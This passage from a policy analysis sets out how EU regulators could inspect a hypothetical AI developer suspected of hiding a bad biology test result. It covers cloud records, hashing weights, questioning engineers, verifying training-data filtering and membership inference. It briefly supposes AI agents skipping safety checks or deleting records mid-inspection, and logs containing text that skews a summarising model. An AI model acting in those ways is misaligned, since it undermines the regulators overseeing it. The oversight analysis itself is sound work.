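A Spanish court accepted a similar approach in 2016. Competition officials had examined an employee's phone during an inspection of a nougat maker, and the company complained that this violated his privacy. The court held that officials had to exclude private documents from the investigation but could take a cursory look to identify them. It noted that the employee had been able to point out personal and privileged files before the search continued. Tolland's researchers could reasonably expect the same opportunity.

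### Records in the cloud and in other countries

An AI developer may have very few servers in its own offices, because it often rents computing power and storage from a cloud company, whose data centres may be in several countries. Officials who visited Tolland's Dublin office might find only laptops, while the training logs could be in Oregon.

Competition authorities have two approaches to this problem. Under what the International Competition Network calls the location approach, officials may search only data in the places their legal order covers. For data abroad, they have to ask the other country for help, and the data may disappear while they wait. The Commission follows the access approach, under which its inspectors may examine whatever the inspected company can access, wherever the server is and whoever owns it. In 2018 it told the OECD that nobody had ever challenged this in court.

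In April 2024, the European Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, on suspicion that it had received unfair foreign subsidies. The inspectors asked for some employees' mailboxes, which were on servers in China. Nuctech said that handing them over could break Chinese law, and later that year it asked the General Court to suspend the inspection decision and the requests.

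The court's president refused interim relief in August 2024, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected Nuctech's appeal in March 2025. Neither was persuaded that storing data in China, or a possible conflict with Chinese law, was enough to put the data out of the Commission's reach. Otherwise, any company could protect its records from inspection by moving them to a country whose laws block disclosure. Because these decisions concerned only interim relief, they did not finally settle how far the Commission's power extends.

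Even if the final ruling were favourable, an inspection of Tolland would face practical difficulties. Its Dublin sales staff can probably open contracts, marketing material and the company-wide chat, but not training logs or unpublished test results. Officials using the staff's computers cannot open folders that the staff themselves lack permission to open. They would learn much more at an office with researchers or system administrators, so they should find out where those people work before choosing which office to inspect.

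The head office could also cut off the local office's access. In May 2015 Quebec tax investigators entered Uber's office in Montreal with a warrant, and staff in San Francisco remotely logged off all its computers. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the investigators left without the evidence they had come for. As soon as they arrive, officials could record what each account can open. If access to the test logs disappeared ten minutes later, they would at least have evidence of obstruction.

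Their position would also be stronger if the inspection decision covered the parent company. The Commission's decision in the IFF case required the American parent and every company it controlled to submit to the inspection, and the Commission later fined the parent as well as the French subsidiary. A decision addressed to Tolland in California would oblige its administrators there to help. The AI Office could not send anyone to California to enforce it, but it might be able to fine a company that wanted to keep selling in the EU.

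Copying 50 terabytes of logs over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than four and a half days, about as long as a typical inspection. Officials could instead search the data in the cloud and copy only what they needed. The International Competition Network suggests using the search functions built into some cloud services. Officials would be relying on a system that Tolland had set up, so they should test it by searching for something they know is there, such as a message they have already seen on a phone.

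The cloud company may have bills and access records that Tolland cannot edit, and these could show that a large computing job ran on a day for which Tolland has no log. Officials may need a separate legal order to get them. The International Competition Network also advises officials to obtain the inspected company's contract with its IT provider and make the inspected company use its rights under that contract to help them.

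### Why the model should stay where it is

The weights of Tolland's model are among its records, but inspectors should not normally copy them. Anyone who stole the copy could run the model without Tolland's monitoring and train away its safeguards. If the model really could help someone make a pathogen, copying it would increase the danger the inspection was meant to reduce, because there would be another place to steal it from. Sealing the copy in an envelope, which may be secure enough for a cable maker's emails, probably wouldn't be secure enough for the weights.

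Inspectors would learn little from a copy of the model's weights alone. Nobody can read weights like a document, and inspectors would need suitable hardware and expertise to run them. To learn how the model behaves, they can have experts test it on the developer's own systems.

During a visit, officials more often need to establish which model they are looking at. They can do this with hashes, without taking the weights away:

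1. Officials list the checkpoints in storage, with the size and date of each file.
2. They run their own hashing program on the developer's system, after testing it on a file whose hash they already know.
3. They write down each hash, the time and the names of the people present, and both sides sign the list.
4. They require the developer to keep the files.

Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, so officials can safely take the list of hashes away. If Tolland later gives outside experts a checkpoint and says it is the one from March, the experts can compare its hash with the list. The Commission says the duty to preserve evidence continues after the inspectors leave. If the AI Office could impose the same duty, Tolland would have to explain any missing checkpoint.

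Hashing checkpoints is manageable if officials choose them carefully. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills two terabytes. A system that reads one gigabyte per second would need about 33 minutes to hash it. Hashing 200 such checkpoints one after another would take more than four and a half days, so officials should start with those closest to the disputed tests and the release.

Different hashes do not prove that Tolland swapped one model for another. Engineers often convert weights to a more compact format or split them into different files before release, and either step changes the hashes. To check whether this explains the difference, officials can ask for the conversion program, run it on the original checkpoint and compare the result with the released model. Matching hashes prove that the files are the same, but not that the model is safe.

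### Records that delete themselves, and too many to read

Companies delete most old data for ordinary reasons, such as storage costs and privacy rules. Of the lawyers who told Steppe and colleagues how long companies keep documents, 73% said five to ten years, but about 6% said that companies often keep some types, such as emails, for less than a year. An AI developer may also delete intermediate checkpoints on a schedule because they are so large.

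An automatic deletion schedule could destroy evidence during the inspection. A litigation hold on email would not stop a separate program from deleting old checkpoints or logs. Officials should therefore ask for a list of every automatic deletion schedule at the start and have the company suspend the relevant ones. They should also copy the schedules, which can help show whether a log was deleted routinely or because somebody changed the settings the week before the inspection.

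AI agents may also keep working during the inspection. An agent that frees up storage could delete an old test run as part of its routine work. Blocking the accounts of Tolland's employees might not stop it, since agents can have their own accounts. Officials should ask which agents can change or delete records, and have the company withdraw those permissions while leaving the agents' existing logs intact.

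Those logs can be enormous. Suppose Tolland runs 1,000 agents and each produces 50,000 words of log a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so it would take more than 400 people to read each day's logs.

Random sampling helps if officials are looking for something common. If one log in a thousand shows an agent skipping a safety check, a random sample of 3,000 logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one such log. But if one log in a million records the failed biology run, the same sample has about a 0.3% chance of including it. To find a single run, officials need to filter the logs by date, checkpoint and test name, which is easier if an insider has told them what to look for.

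For very large collections, the International Competition Network suggests software that uses the documents officials have already marked as relevant to find similar ones. The software can also map who wrote to whom. A language model could also summarise what each agent did, but it would have to run on a system that Tolland did not control, and preferably should not be Tolland's own model. The logs might also contain text that, accidentally or deliberately, makes the model's summaries inaccurate.

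Forensic rules require officials to document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the search and get the same result. A language model used in the search may give different answers to the same question, so officials should keep a record of its exact version, settings, instructions and output. They should also read the original of every log they intend to use as evidence, since a company could easily challenge a finding based only on the model's summary.

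## Asking staff for explanations during the visit

Asking the engineer who started a test run may be the quickest way to find it among millions of log entries. Inspectors can ask during the visit and use any new search term they learn before they wipe their copies of the data.

### What inspectors may ask

In EU competition cases, inspectors may question "any representative or member of staff" about the subject of the inspection, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024). A company therefore cannot limit them to its chosen spokesperson. Inspectors may record the answers in any form, and the company receives a copy afterwards.

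The company must also explain how its IT systems work, and its staff may have to run specific commands on them. At an AI developer, this duty could be more useful to inspectors than the right to ask questions. An engineer who has to list every biology test on the evaluation server can't be nearly as vague as one who describes the tests from memory.

An employee may also give a wrong answer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 773/2004* (2004), if the company had not authorised that person to speak for it, the Commission sets a deadline by which the company can correct or add to the answer. The original answer stays in the file beside the correction, and the Commission can fine a company that fails to correct a misleading answer. If a Tolland engineer said there had been five biology runs and the company later wrote that there had been one, officials would have both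 statements and a good reason to check the logs.

Article 75a, as adopted, gives the AI Office a similar power to ask about "factors or documents", presumably a slip for "facts or documents", but sets no period for corrections. The draft rules on these proceedings that the Commission published in October 2026 mainly concern access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The AI Office would be wise to offer a correction period anyway, since it has no interest in relying on an engineer's accidental misstatement.

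Under Article 75c of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel correct or complete answers, provided that it ordered the inspection by formal decision. For Tolland, with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day. This should work well against a refusal to answer, because the company can stop the penalty by answering, but it doesn't help with a false answer that nobody has recognised as false.

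Article 75a does not cover general-purpose models, and the Act gives officials no equivalent power to question staff about them. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, a model's developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing to any preliminary findings the Commission makes against it.

### Why an explanation is not an interview

In competition cases the Commission can also hold formal interviews outside an inspection, but only with a person "who consents to be interviewed" (Regulation 1/2003, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Power to take statements*). Officials must tell the person that the interview is voluntary and offer them a chance to correct the record.

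The Commission rarely uses its power to interview people, and Linklaters points out that it cannot penalise an interviewee who gives false or misleading information. Nobody risks a fine for a misleading answer in an interview arranged weeks ahead, even though a company risks one if an employee gives a misleading answer during a raid.

In July 2025, as part of a wider reform, the European Commission's *Call for evidence for an impact assessment* suggested letting the Commission summon people for questioning. According to Paul Weiss's *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), the Commission was considering sanctions for those who did not comply. Slides in the Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025) show that national competition authorities supported the idea. The Commission planned to propose a law in the third quarter of 2026, for adoption in 2027 or 2028,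 but does not appear to have published one by early December. Any such law would apply to competition cases and would not change the AI Act.

Companies and their lawyers wanted safeguards in return. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* lists advance notice, legal representation for both the company and the individual, and a right to review and correct the record. These requests are reasonable, but advance notice would give colleagues time to agree on a story. Compulsory interviews would therefore be a poor substitute for questions during a surprise visit, although they could be useful afterwards.

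### What the company and its staff may refuse to answer

The main limit on questions to companies comes from a case brought by Orkem, a French chemical company that the European Commission suspected of joining a plastics cartel. In 1989 the Court of Justice held that the Commission may make a company state facts and hand over documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. But it may not force answers that amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself. The Court allowed questions about when the producers had met and who had attended, but annulled questions about the joint measures they had taken to support prices and how they had shared out sales targets. Orkem received its questions in writing, but the same limit should apply to questions asked in person.

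Asking for a fact can come close to asking for an admission. The European Commission demanded that the German pipe maker Mannesmannröhren-Werke describe the purpose of certain meetings with competitors and what they had decided there, if it could find no documents about them. In 2001 the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, annulled that demand. In a cartel the agreement is itself the offence, so describing the decision comes close to confessing. Approving a model's release, by contrast, is lawful, so officials could probably ask Tolland when its safety committee had done so.

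Individuals have a wider right to silence than companies. Consob, the Italian financial regulator, fined a man €300,000 for insider trading and a further €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he had repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions at it. In his case, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that an authority may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties severe enough to count as criminal. The right covers questions about plain facts, but not refusing to attend a hearing or stalling to delay it.

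An engineer at Tolland would rarely be in that man's position, because the EU AI Act's fines for developers fall on the company. But an engineer who had altered a test log might fear prosecution for fraud under national law, and could then refuse even to say who had opened the file. Officials would have to get the answer from the access records or from a colleague who did not fear prosecution. Article 75d of the Act requires full respect for the company's rights of defence but does not specify when an employee may stay silent, so the courts would probably have to decide that.

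### Four questions for Tolland's engineers

Suppose that lawmakers have extended Article 75a to models, and that officials are at Tolland under an inspection decision about omitted biology test results. They have found a chat message in which somebody suggests leaving "the bad one" out of the model card. They could put any of these questions to an engineer:

| Question | Must Tolland answer? | Likely result |
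|---|---|---|
| "Please open the configuration of the biology run from 12 March. Which checkpoint did it test?" | Yes | The exact model version and settings, which officials can copy |
| "What does 'the bad one' mean in this message?" | Probably, since it asks for an explanation of a document | A name or date to search for, if the engineer is honest |
| "Was the training data safe?" | No, because the decision does not cover training data | Very little |
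| "Did you leave out the March run to hide the danger?" | No, because it asks for an admission | A denial |

Officials learn the most by asking an engineer to open the configuration, because the engineer does not have to remember or judge anything. Officials can then compare what is on the screen with the evaluation log.

"Is the training data safe?" would be a bad question even if the inspection decision covered it. "Safe" could mean that the data contained no viruses, no personal information or no hazardous biology texts, and an engineer could honestly say yes while thinking of a different meaning than the officials had in mind. Officials would do better to ask the engineer to open the training run's configuration and show them which files it read.

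Officials can also break up the question of whether the developer hid the danger into smaller ones, such as who chose the runs for the model card, when that person first saw the March score, and which drafts included it. They can check each answer against messages and file histories, and together the answers might prove concealment without a confession. Officials should avoid asking who decided to "omit" the run, because the word implies concealment, which they still have to prove.

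If an engineer volunteers an admission anyway, officials should write down exactly what they had asked, so that Tolland cannot later argue that they forced it.

### What unprepared answers add

Nobody seems to have compared staff's answers during raids with their companies' later written replies. The closest thing to evidence is lawyers' advice to clients. Hogan Lovells reports that members of one lawyers' association advise against interviews because they are "less predictable" than written submissions. Lawyers evidently expect less control over spoken answers, but those answers can still be wrong.

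Psychologists have studied police interviews much more closely, and the first lesson from their work is that officials should not trust their impressions of who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An engineer who seems nervous during a visit may be nervous because they have never met an inspector before.

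Officials can do better by comparing what people say. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed the two members of each pair about a lunch they said they had eaten together, which some pairs had invented. The liars' answers matched well on questions they had expected. When they were asked for something unexpected, such as a sketch of the restaurant's layout, their answers matched less well, and the researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

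A team of inspectors can question several engineers at once in separate rooms. If Tolland's staff had agreed to say that the March run was a technical failure, the inspectors could ask each of them what failed, who noticed it and where that person reported it.

Separate questioning helps with honest witnesses too. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed the two people in each pair slightly different films of the same event. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they could only have learned from the partner. A developer that calls its staff together to prepare a written reply may unintentionally blend their memories in the same way.

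The order in which officials reveal their evidence also matters. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), in which 82 police trainees questioned people about a staged theft. Half the trainees had learned to ask about the evidence before disclosing it, so that a liar might contradict something the interviewer already knew. These trainees correctly judged whether the person was lying in 85% of cases, compared with 56% for the others.

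At Tolland, officials who had already found five runs in the log could first ask an engineer how many there had been. An engineer who said "one" would then have to explain why the log showed five. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the engineer thinking the officials meant only the final test.

These experiments probably overstate the method's accuracy. The suspects lied about something that had just happened, while Tolland's engineers would have to recall one of thousands of runs from months earlier. Even 85% accuracy would leave many mistakes if most staff were honest. If two of 20 engineers were lying and officials judged 85% of each group correctly, they would on average suspect 1.7 liars and 2.7 honest engineers. A contradiction is a good reason to look for a particular record, but officials should not treat it as proof.

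### Guesses, gaps and lawyers

Many people would rather guess than tell an official that they don't know. An engineer who had never worked on the training data might say that the biology filter "was definitely on" because everyone in the office believed it. Officials can reduce guessing by asking how the person knows and saying that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. They should record whether the engineer saw something happen or only heard about it.

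A careful answer can also be wrong. Suppose one team tested two checkpoints and another team tested three. An engineer on the first team might truthfully report every test she knew of and still omit the other team's three. A written reply can draw on both teams' knowledge, so a document request is better for questions that no single employee can answer. Officials could send the request after the visit, when they have copies of the logs to check the reply against.

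Company lawyers can also influence the answers. They may properly object to questions outside the subject matter, and a good lawyer will stop an engineer from speculating. But the lawyer represents the company, whose interests may differ from the engineer's. The company will also get a copy of the engineer's answers, which might lead an employee to claim not to remember. The company can then use the correction period to tone down a damaging answer, for example by explaining that four of the five runs were only "calibration". Officials would have to find out whether anyone at Tolland had called them that before the inspection.

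### Sworn testimony in the United States

American litigation is a slower but more forceful way to get answers from staff. In a deposition, a lawyer for the other side questions a witness under oath before the trial, normally for up to seven hours in one day. The witness's own lawyer can object, but the witness usually still has to answer unless the question concerns privileged communications. A judge can order a reluctant witness to answer, and lying under oath is punishable by up to five years in prison. If the case goes to trial, the other side can cross-examine the witness in front of a jury. Such testimony has revealed a good deal about how OpenAI made some of its decisions.

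The rules also deal with employees who know only their own part of the work. The other side can list topics, such as "all biology tests between January and May", and the company must choose someone to testify on its behalf and prepare that person with all the information reasonably available to it. Tolland could not meet this requirement by sending only an engineer who knew about just two of the five runs.

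American companies cannot refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves, so they have less protection than Orkem had. Individuals can refuse, but in a civil case the jury may hold their silence against them.

The disadvantage of depositions is that they usually take place months or years after the events, and lawyers spend many hours preparing important witnesses. The Federal Trade Commission can compel sworn testimony without first filing a lawsuit, which is quicker, but the witness still gets notice. Only a search brings investigators face to face with staff who have had no time to prepare. Federal agents with a criminal warrant can ask to question employees on the spot. Employees may refuse, but some do talk. If an engineer told the agents that there had been five runs and testified a year later that there had been one, a lawyer could confront the engineer with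 the earlier answer in front of the jury.

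## Checking a claim about training data

Tolland's claim (a), that it removed hazardous biology texts from the training data, could be false even if an engineer sincerely tells officials that the biology filter was on. Officials have to find out what the filter removed and whether the released model was trained on the remaining files.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after training. If Tolland never filtered its data, its customers are relying on a protection they don't have.

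Officials first need to know what Tolland meant by "hazardous". Some developers' claims are easy to define. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. An inspector could look up any genome in the data and see whether it belongs to such a virus. But "hazardous biology texts" has no agreed definition, so in practice it means whatever Tolland's filter removed. Officials should ask for the filter's rules and the score at which it dropped a document. If Tolland set that score so high that the filter removed only 40 documents, claim (a) would be technically true but of little use.

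### From source files to checkpoint

Suppose Tolland says it finished the filter on 5 January 2026 and started training on 12 January. Someone could falsify the evidence for this at several points, but each false record would have to agree with other records that the forger may not control.

| Link | What a false record could look like | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | A list of collected texts that omits a virology archive | Download logs that show the archive arriving |
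| Filter code | A strict filter that an engineer wrote in June and dated 5 January | The code-hosting company's record of when the file arrived |
| Filtered files | A clean folder that Tolland created after the training run | Storage bills that show no second copy of the data in January |
| Data manifest | An edited list that names the clean folder | Access logs that show the training machines reading the original folder |
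| Training log | A log with three days missing, when the run read other data | Computing bills for those three days, or checkpoints saved during them |
| Checkpoint | A checkpoint from a cleaner run that Tolland never released | A hash that does not match the released model |

Software teams usually keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, where each saved version contains a hash of the one before. Altering an old version therefore changes the hashes of all later ones. But engineers can give a new version any date, so a date in the code history proves little by itself. Officials should compare the history with copies on engineers' laptops and with the hosting company's records.

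Storage bills can show that a second copy of the data existed but reveal little about what was in it. At two cents per gigabyte per month, 60 terabytes of text cost $1,200 a month to store, and a separate filtered copy would roughly double the bill. If the filter removed 1% of the text, the filtered copy would cost only $12 a month less than the original, a difference too small to notice in a developer's cloud bill.

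Access logs are better evidence because they record which account opened which file and when, but cloud customers often have to turn on this logging themselves, so Tolland may have an innocent reason for not having any. Tolland may also have filtered the text as the training machines loaded it, without storing a filtered copy. The manifest would then list the unfiltered files even though claim (a) was true, and officials would need the run's settings to see whether the filter was on.

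Flawless records of the January run would not be enough if Tolland had started it from the weights of an older model trained on unfiltered text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a similar trick, in which a developer trains first on its own private data and then on the approved data. Hazardous texts can also enter during fine-tuning, the shorter rounds of training that follow the main run. Officials therefore need the history of the starting weights and the manifest for every later round.

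Inspectors can also look for exceptions to the filter. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers log waivers for particular data sources along with their filtering policies and dataset versions. Tolland might have let a virology archive skip the filter because the filter kept removing harmless textbooks. The filter code would still look strict, and only the waiver would explain how the archive got into the training data.

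If part of this history is missing, officials probably cannot rebuild it. Programmers can often recreate the build records of ordinary software by building it again. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this does not work for a trained model, because repeating the run does not exactly reproduce the result. The record that tracking tools such as Weights & Biases collect during training is therefore the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from, and officials should copy it early. *AIBoMGen* (2026) proposes a safer arrangement for future models, with a neutral platform recording the datasets, settings and outputs during training.

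### Sixty terabytes and a random sample

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion of them for Llama 3, so 15 trillion is a realistic figure for Tolland. At about four bytes per token, the text fits on a few large disks:

**15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes**

**60,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte per second = 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours**

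Officials could copy this overnight and most of the next morning if Tolland's storage were fast enough.

Reading it is much harder. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion documents. Officials could take a random sample and look for hazardous texts in it. The chance that the sample misses all of them is:

**(1 − share of hazardous documents)^(sample size)**

If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a sample of 30,000 should contain three on average, and it will contain none about 5% of the time. A sample that size is therefore a good test of whether Tolland filtered its data at all, provided hazardous texts were at least that common in the unfiltered data.

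The sample is a poor test of whether the filter worked well. Suppose the filter removed 99% of the hazardous documents, so that one document in a million is still hazardous. A sample of the same size would miss all of them 97% of the time, although 15,000 would still be in the training data. To have a 95% chance of finding one, officials would need a sample of about three million documents.

Officials can do better by sampling where hazardous texts are likely to be. If all 15,000 hazardous documents came from scientific archives that made up 1% of the data, one in 10,000 documents in those archives would be hazardous, and a random sample of 30,000 from the archives would have a 5% chance of missing them all. Officials could also run Tolland's own filter over the supposedly filtered files. It should remove almost nothing, and if it removed thousands of documents, Tolland would have to explain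 why they were still there.

These calculations hold only if officials recognise every hazardous text they sample. Checking 30,000 documents at a minute each would take one person 500 hours, so software would have to do most of the sorting. If the software missed one hazardous document in five, the 5% chance of finding none would rise to about 9%. Biologists would also have to check what it flagged, since many harmless textbooks discuss dangerous viruses.

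Officials should pick the sample themselves from the files that the training machines read, according to the access logs. Otherwise, Tolland could show them a clean folder and train on another one, and no sample from the clean folder, however large, would reveal this. If there are no access logs, officials need some other way to tie the data to the model.

### Tying the data to the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. One of the paper's methods relies on temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts text unusually well for a while after training on it. If Tolland's log shows that the model trained on a batch of chemistry textbooks just before the run saved a checkpoint, that checkpoint should be unusually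 good at predicting those textbooks. Another method requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a computer derives its "random" choices, so that the developer cannot pick a convenient one later.

Choi and colleagues caught many kinds of attempts to cheat, but their method is less useful for claim (a). It can confirm that the run used the texts on Tolland's manifest, but officials want to know whether it also used other texts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still left for future research the question of how to prove that a developer did not use particular data. It also noted that Choi and colleagues' method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the developer does not fully know the data before training starts.

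Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the 2023 approach rarely detected added data. They built software that records every training step as it happens. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step and a hash of the data used. The software signs the entries in a chain, so that nobody can remove one unnoticed, and repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produced the new weights. A verifier can later ask whether the run used a particular text.

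The chance of catching a cheat follows the same formula as for the document sample. If Tolland used undeclared data in 300 steps, a check that repeats 1% of all steps would miss all 300 about 5% of the time. If it used undeclared data in only one step, the check would usually miss that step. In the experiments, the software caught nearly all cheating on a scale that earlier research had found to be harmful.

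Liu and Sharma tested models with up to two billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. The software added at most 19% to the training time. The method also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. Inspectors might help by arriving during a training run and checking that the program is genuine. Because the method compares hashes, it would not detect a hazardous paper that Tolland had paraphrased before training.

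Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further in *OPEN-1B* and made a training run that anyone can repeat exactly. Normally this is impossible because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and over a long run these differences produce slightly different weights.

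The team fixed the order of every calculation, which slowed the run somewhat. The random seed and the data manifests also determine the order of the training text. Anyone can therefore repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the weights match to the last digit. Nobody could repeat the whole run this way, so the team suggests that many volunteers each check a few steps.

Few commercial developers would publish their data and checkpoints as this team did. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced fine-tuning, also requires the auditor to see checkpoints and batches of data. Officials with a legal right to examine both would get this access more easily than a customer would.

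Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the disclosure, because they let someone verify a statement without seeing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that ordinary records can show which datasets a run was allowed to use, while such proofs can show which batches it actually used. But proving every step is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a tiny model with ten million weights.

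*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation, and the amount does not depend on the number of training steps. It certifies that a checkpoint achieves a certain result on inputs the auditor picks. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this idea to large language models. Tolland could use it to prove that its released model is bad at predicting the text of hazardous papers, without handing over the weights. That would be useful to know, but it would not prove that Tolland had kept those papers out of the training data.

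Most of these methods have to be in place before training starts, so it is too late to use them on the model Tolland has already released. Officials could still ask Tolland to repeat the training between two saved checkpoints, using the data on the manifest, and compare the result with the original. If a 60-day run saved 1,000 checkpoints, repeating one interval would take about an hour and a half on the same machines. A large difference would suggest that the manifest was wrong. But a few hundred hazardous documents might change the weights too little to distinguish from the rounding differences.

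### Looking for traces of a text in the model

Researchers can also test the finished model for signs that it was trained on a particular text, a method called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work on commercial services, using data that included hospital discharge records. With language models, testers typically measure how well the model predicts each word of a text. If it predicts that text much better than similar ones, it may have been trained on it.

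The method is attractive because testers need only query the model, but researchers have raised serious objections to using it as proof. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests often wrongly flag data that resembles the training data. At Tolland, a test could flag a hazardous paper because the model had been trained on a harmless review that summarised it. The company's lawyers could then demonstrate the same error in court on texts that were never used in training.

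*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection, that a convincing test needs a known rate of false alarms. Measuring that rate requires otherwise identical models that were not trained on the text, and for a large model these are too expensive to train. Inspectors have a partial remedy that outsiders lack, because they can compare checkpoints from before and after the model was supposedly trained on the text. But a model gets better at predicting most text as training goes on, so they would also have to check whether it improved less on similar texts.

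A developer can also defeat the tests deliberately. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts before fine-tuning a model on them, then ran nine tests using the original wording. The tests performed much worse than on a model trained on the originals, even though the paraphrases kept the meaning. For claim (a) the meaning is what matters, because a paraphrased recipe for a pathogen still explains how to make it.

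A negative result would do little to clear Tolland either. Ertan and colleagues note that the tests mostly fail on pretraining data, because a model typically sees each text only once.

Zhang and colleagues recommend sounder methods, including canaries, which are unusual strings that someone plants in a text to recognise it later. Suppose a virology archive had picked one random string out of 1,000, published it with its papers and kept the other 999 secret. If Tolland's model predicted the published string better than all the others, that would be strong evidence that Tolland had trained on a copy of the archive, because the chance of it happening by luck would be one in 1,000. This method works only if somebody planted the string before Tolland collected its data.

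Another method is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the passage, although the passage might have come from another website that quoted it. Developers add filters that stop their models from reciting protected text, so testers may need the model without its filters, or old logs of its answers. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of outputs from before it introduced such a filter.

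### What the copyright lawsuits uncovered

Lawsuits by authors and publishers have produced the most detailed outside checks of what AI developers trained their models on. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on laptops it provided.

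In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI shut down searches in progress. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines the experts were using. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports that the publishers said they had lost a week's worth of results, and eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that they had to redo weeks of work.

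OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have stored its searches, and that no actual data was lost. On either account, the experts lost work because they had left it on a machine that OpenAI controlled. Inspectors at Tolland should save their results on their own equipment at the end of every day or more often.

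The publishers now say the sandbox was unnecessary. In April 2026 they questioned an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, under oath for a second time, and claim his answers show that OpenAI had already searched its data for their articles. They asked the court to penalise the company. Most of the testimony is blacked out in the public documents, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

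If the publishers are right, they spent months doing by hand what OpenAI could have done with its own software. Inspectors could avoid the same problem at Tolland by having an engineer show them every tool the company uses to search its data, and by looking through the code for other search tools.

Access to records is also of little use if nobody can read them. In December 2025 OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers wanted to check for copies of their articles. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI had used an AI tool to black out personal details. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and the judge called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions the following month.

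In the authors' case against OpenAI, the developer had deleted the data itself. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge in the case, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018 from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that offers free copies. OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted the two datasets in mid-2022. Its lawyers first said it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", but later withdrew that explanation and said the reasons were covered by legal privilege.

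OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets, though the authors say they are incomplete. A magistrate judge also ordered it to hand over Slack messages about deleting the LibGen files. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) quotes her finding that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". But in February 2026 Stein overturned a broader order that would have made OpenAI reveal what its lawyers had advised. The authors therefore know when OpenAI deleted the books and who took part in the decision, but may never learn the full reason.

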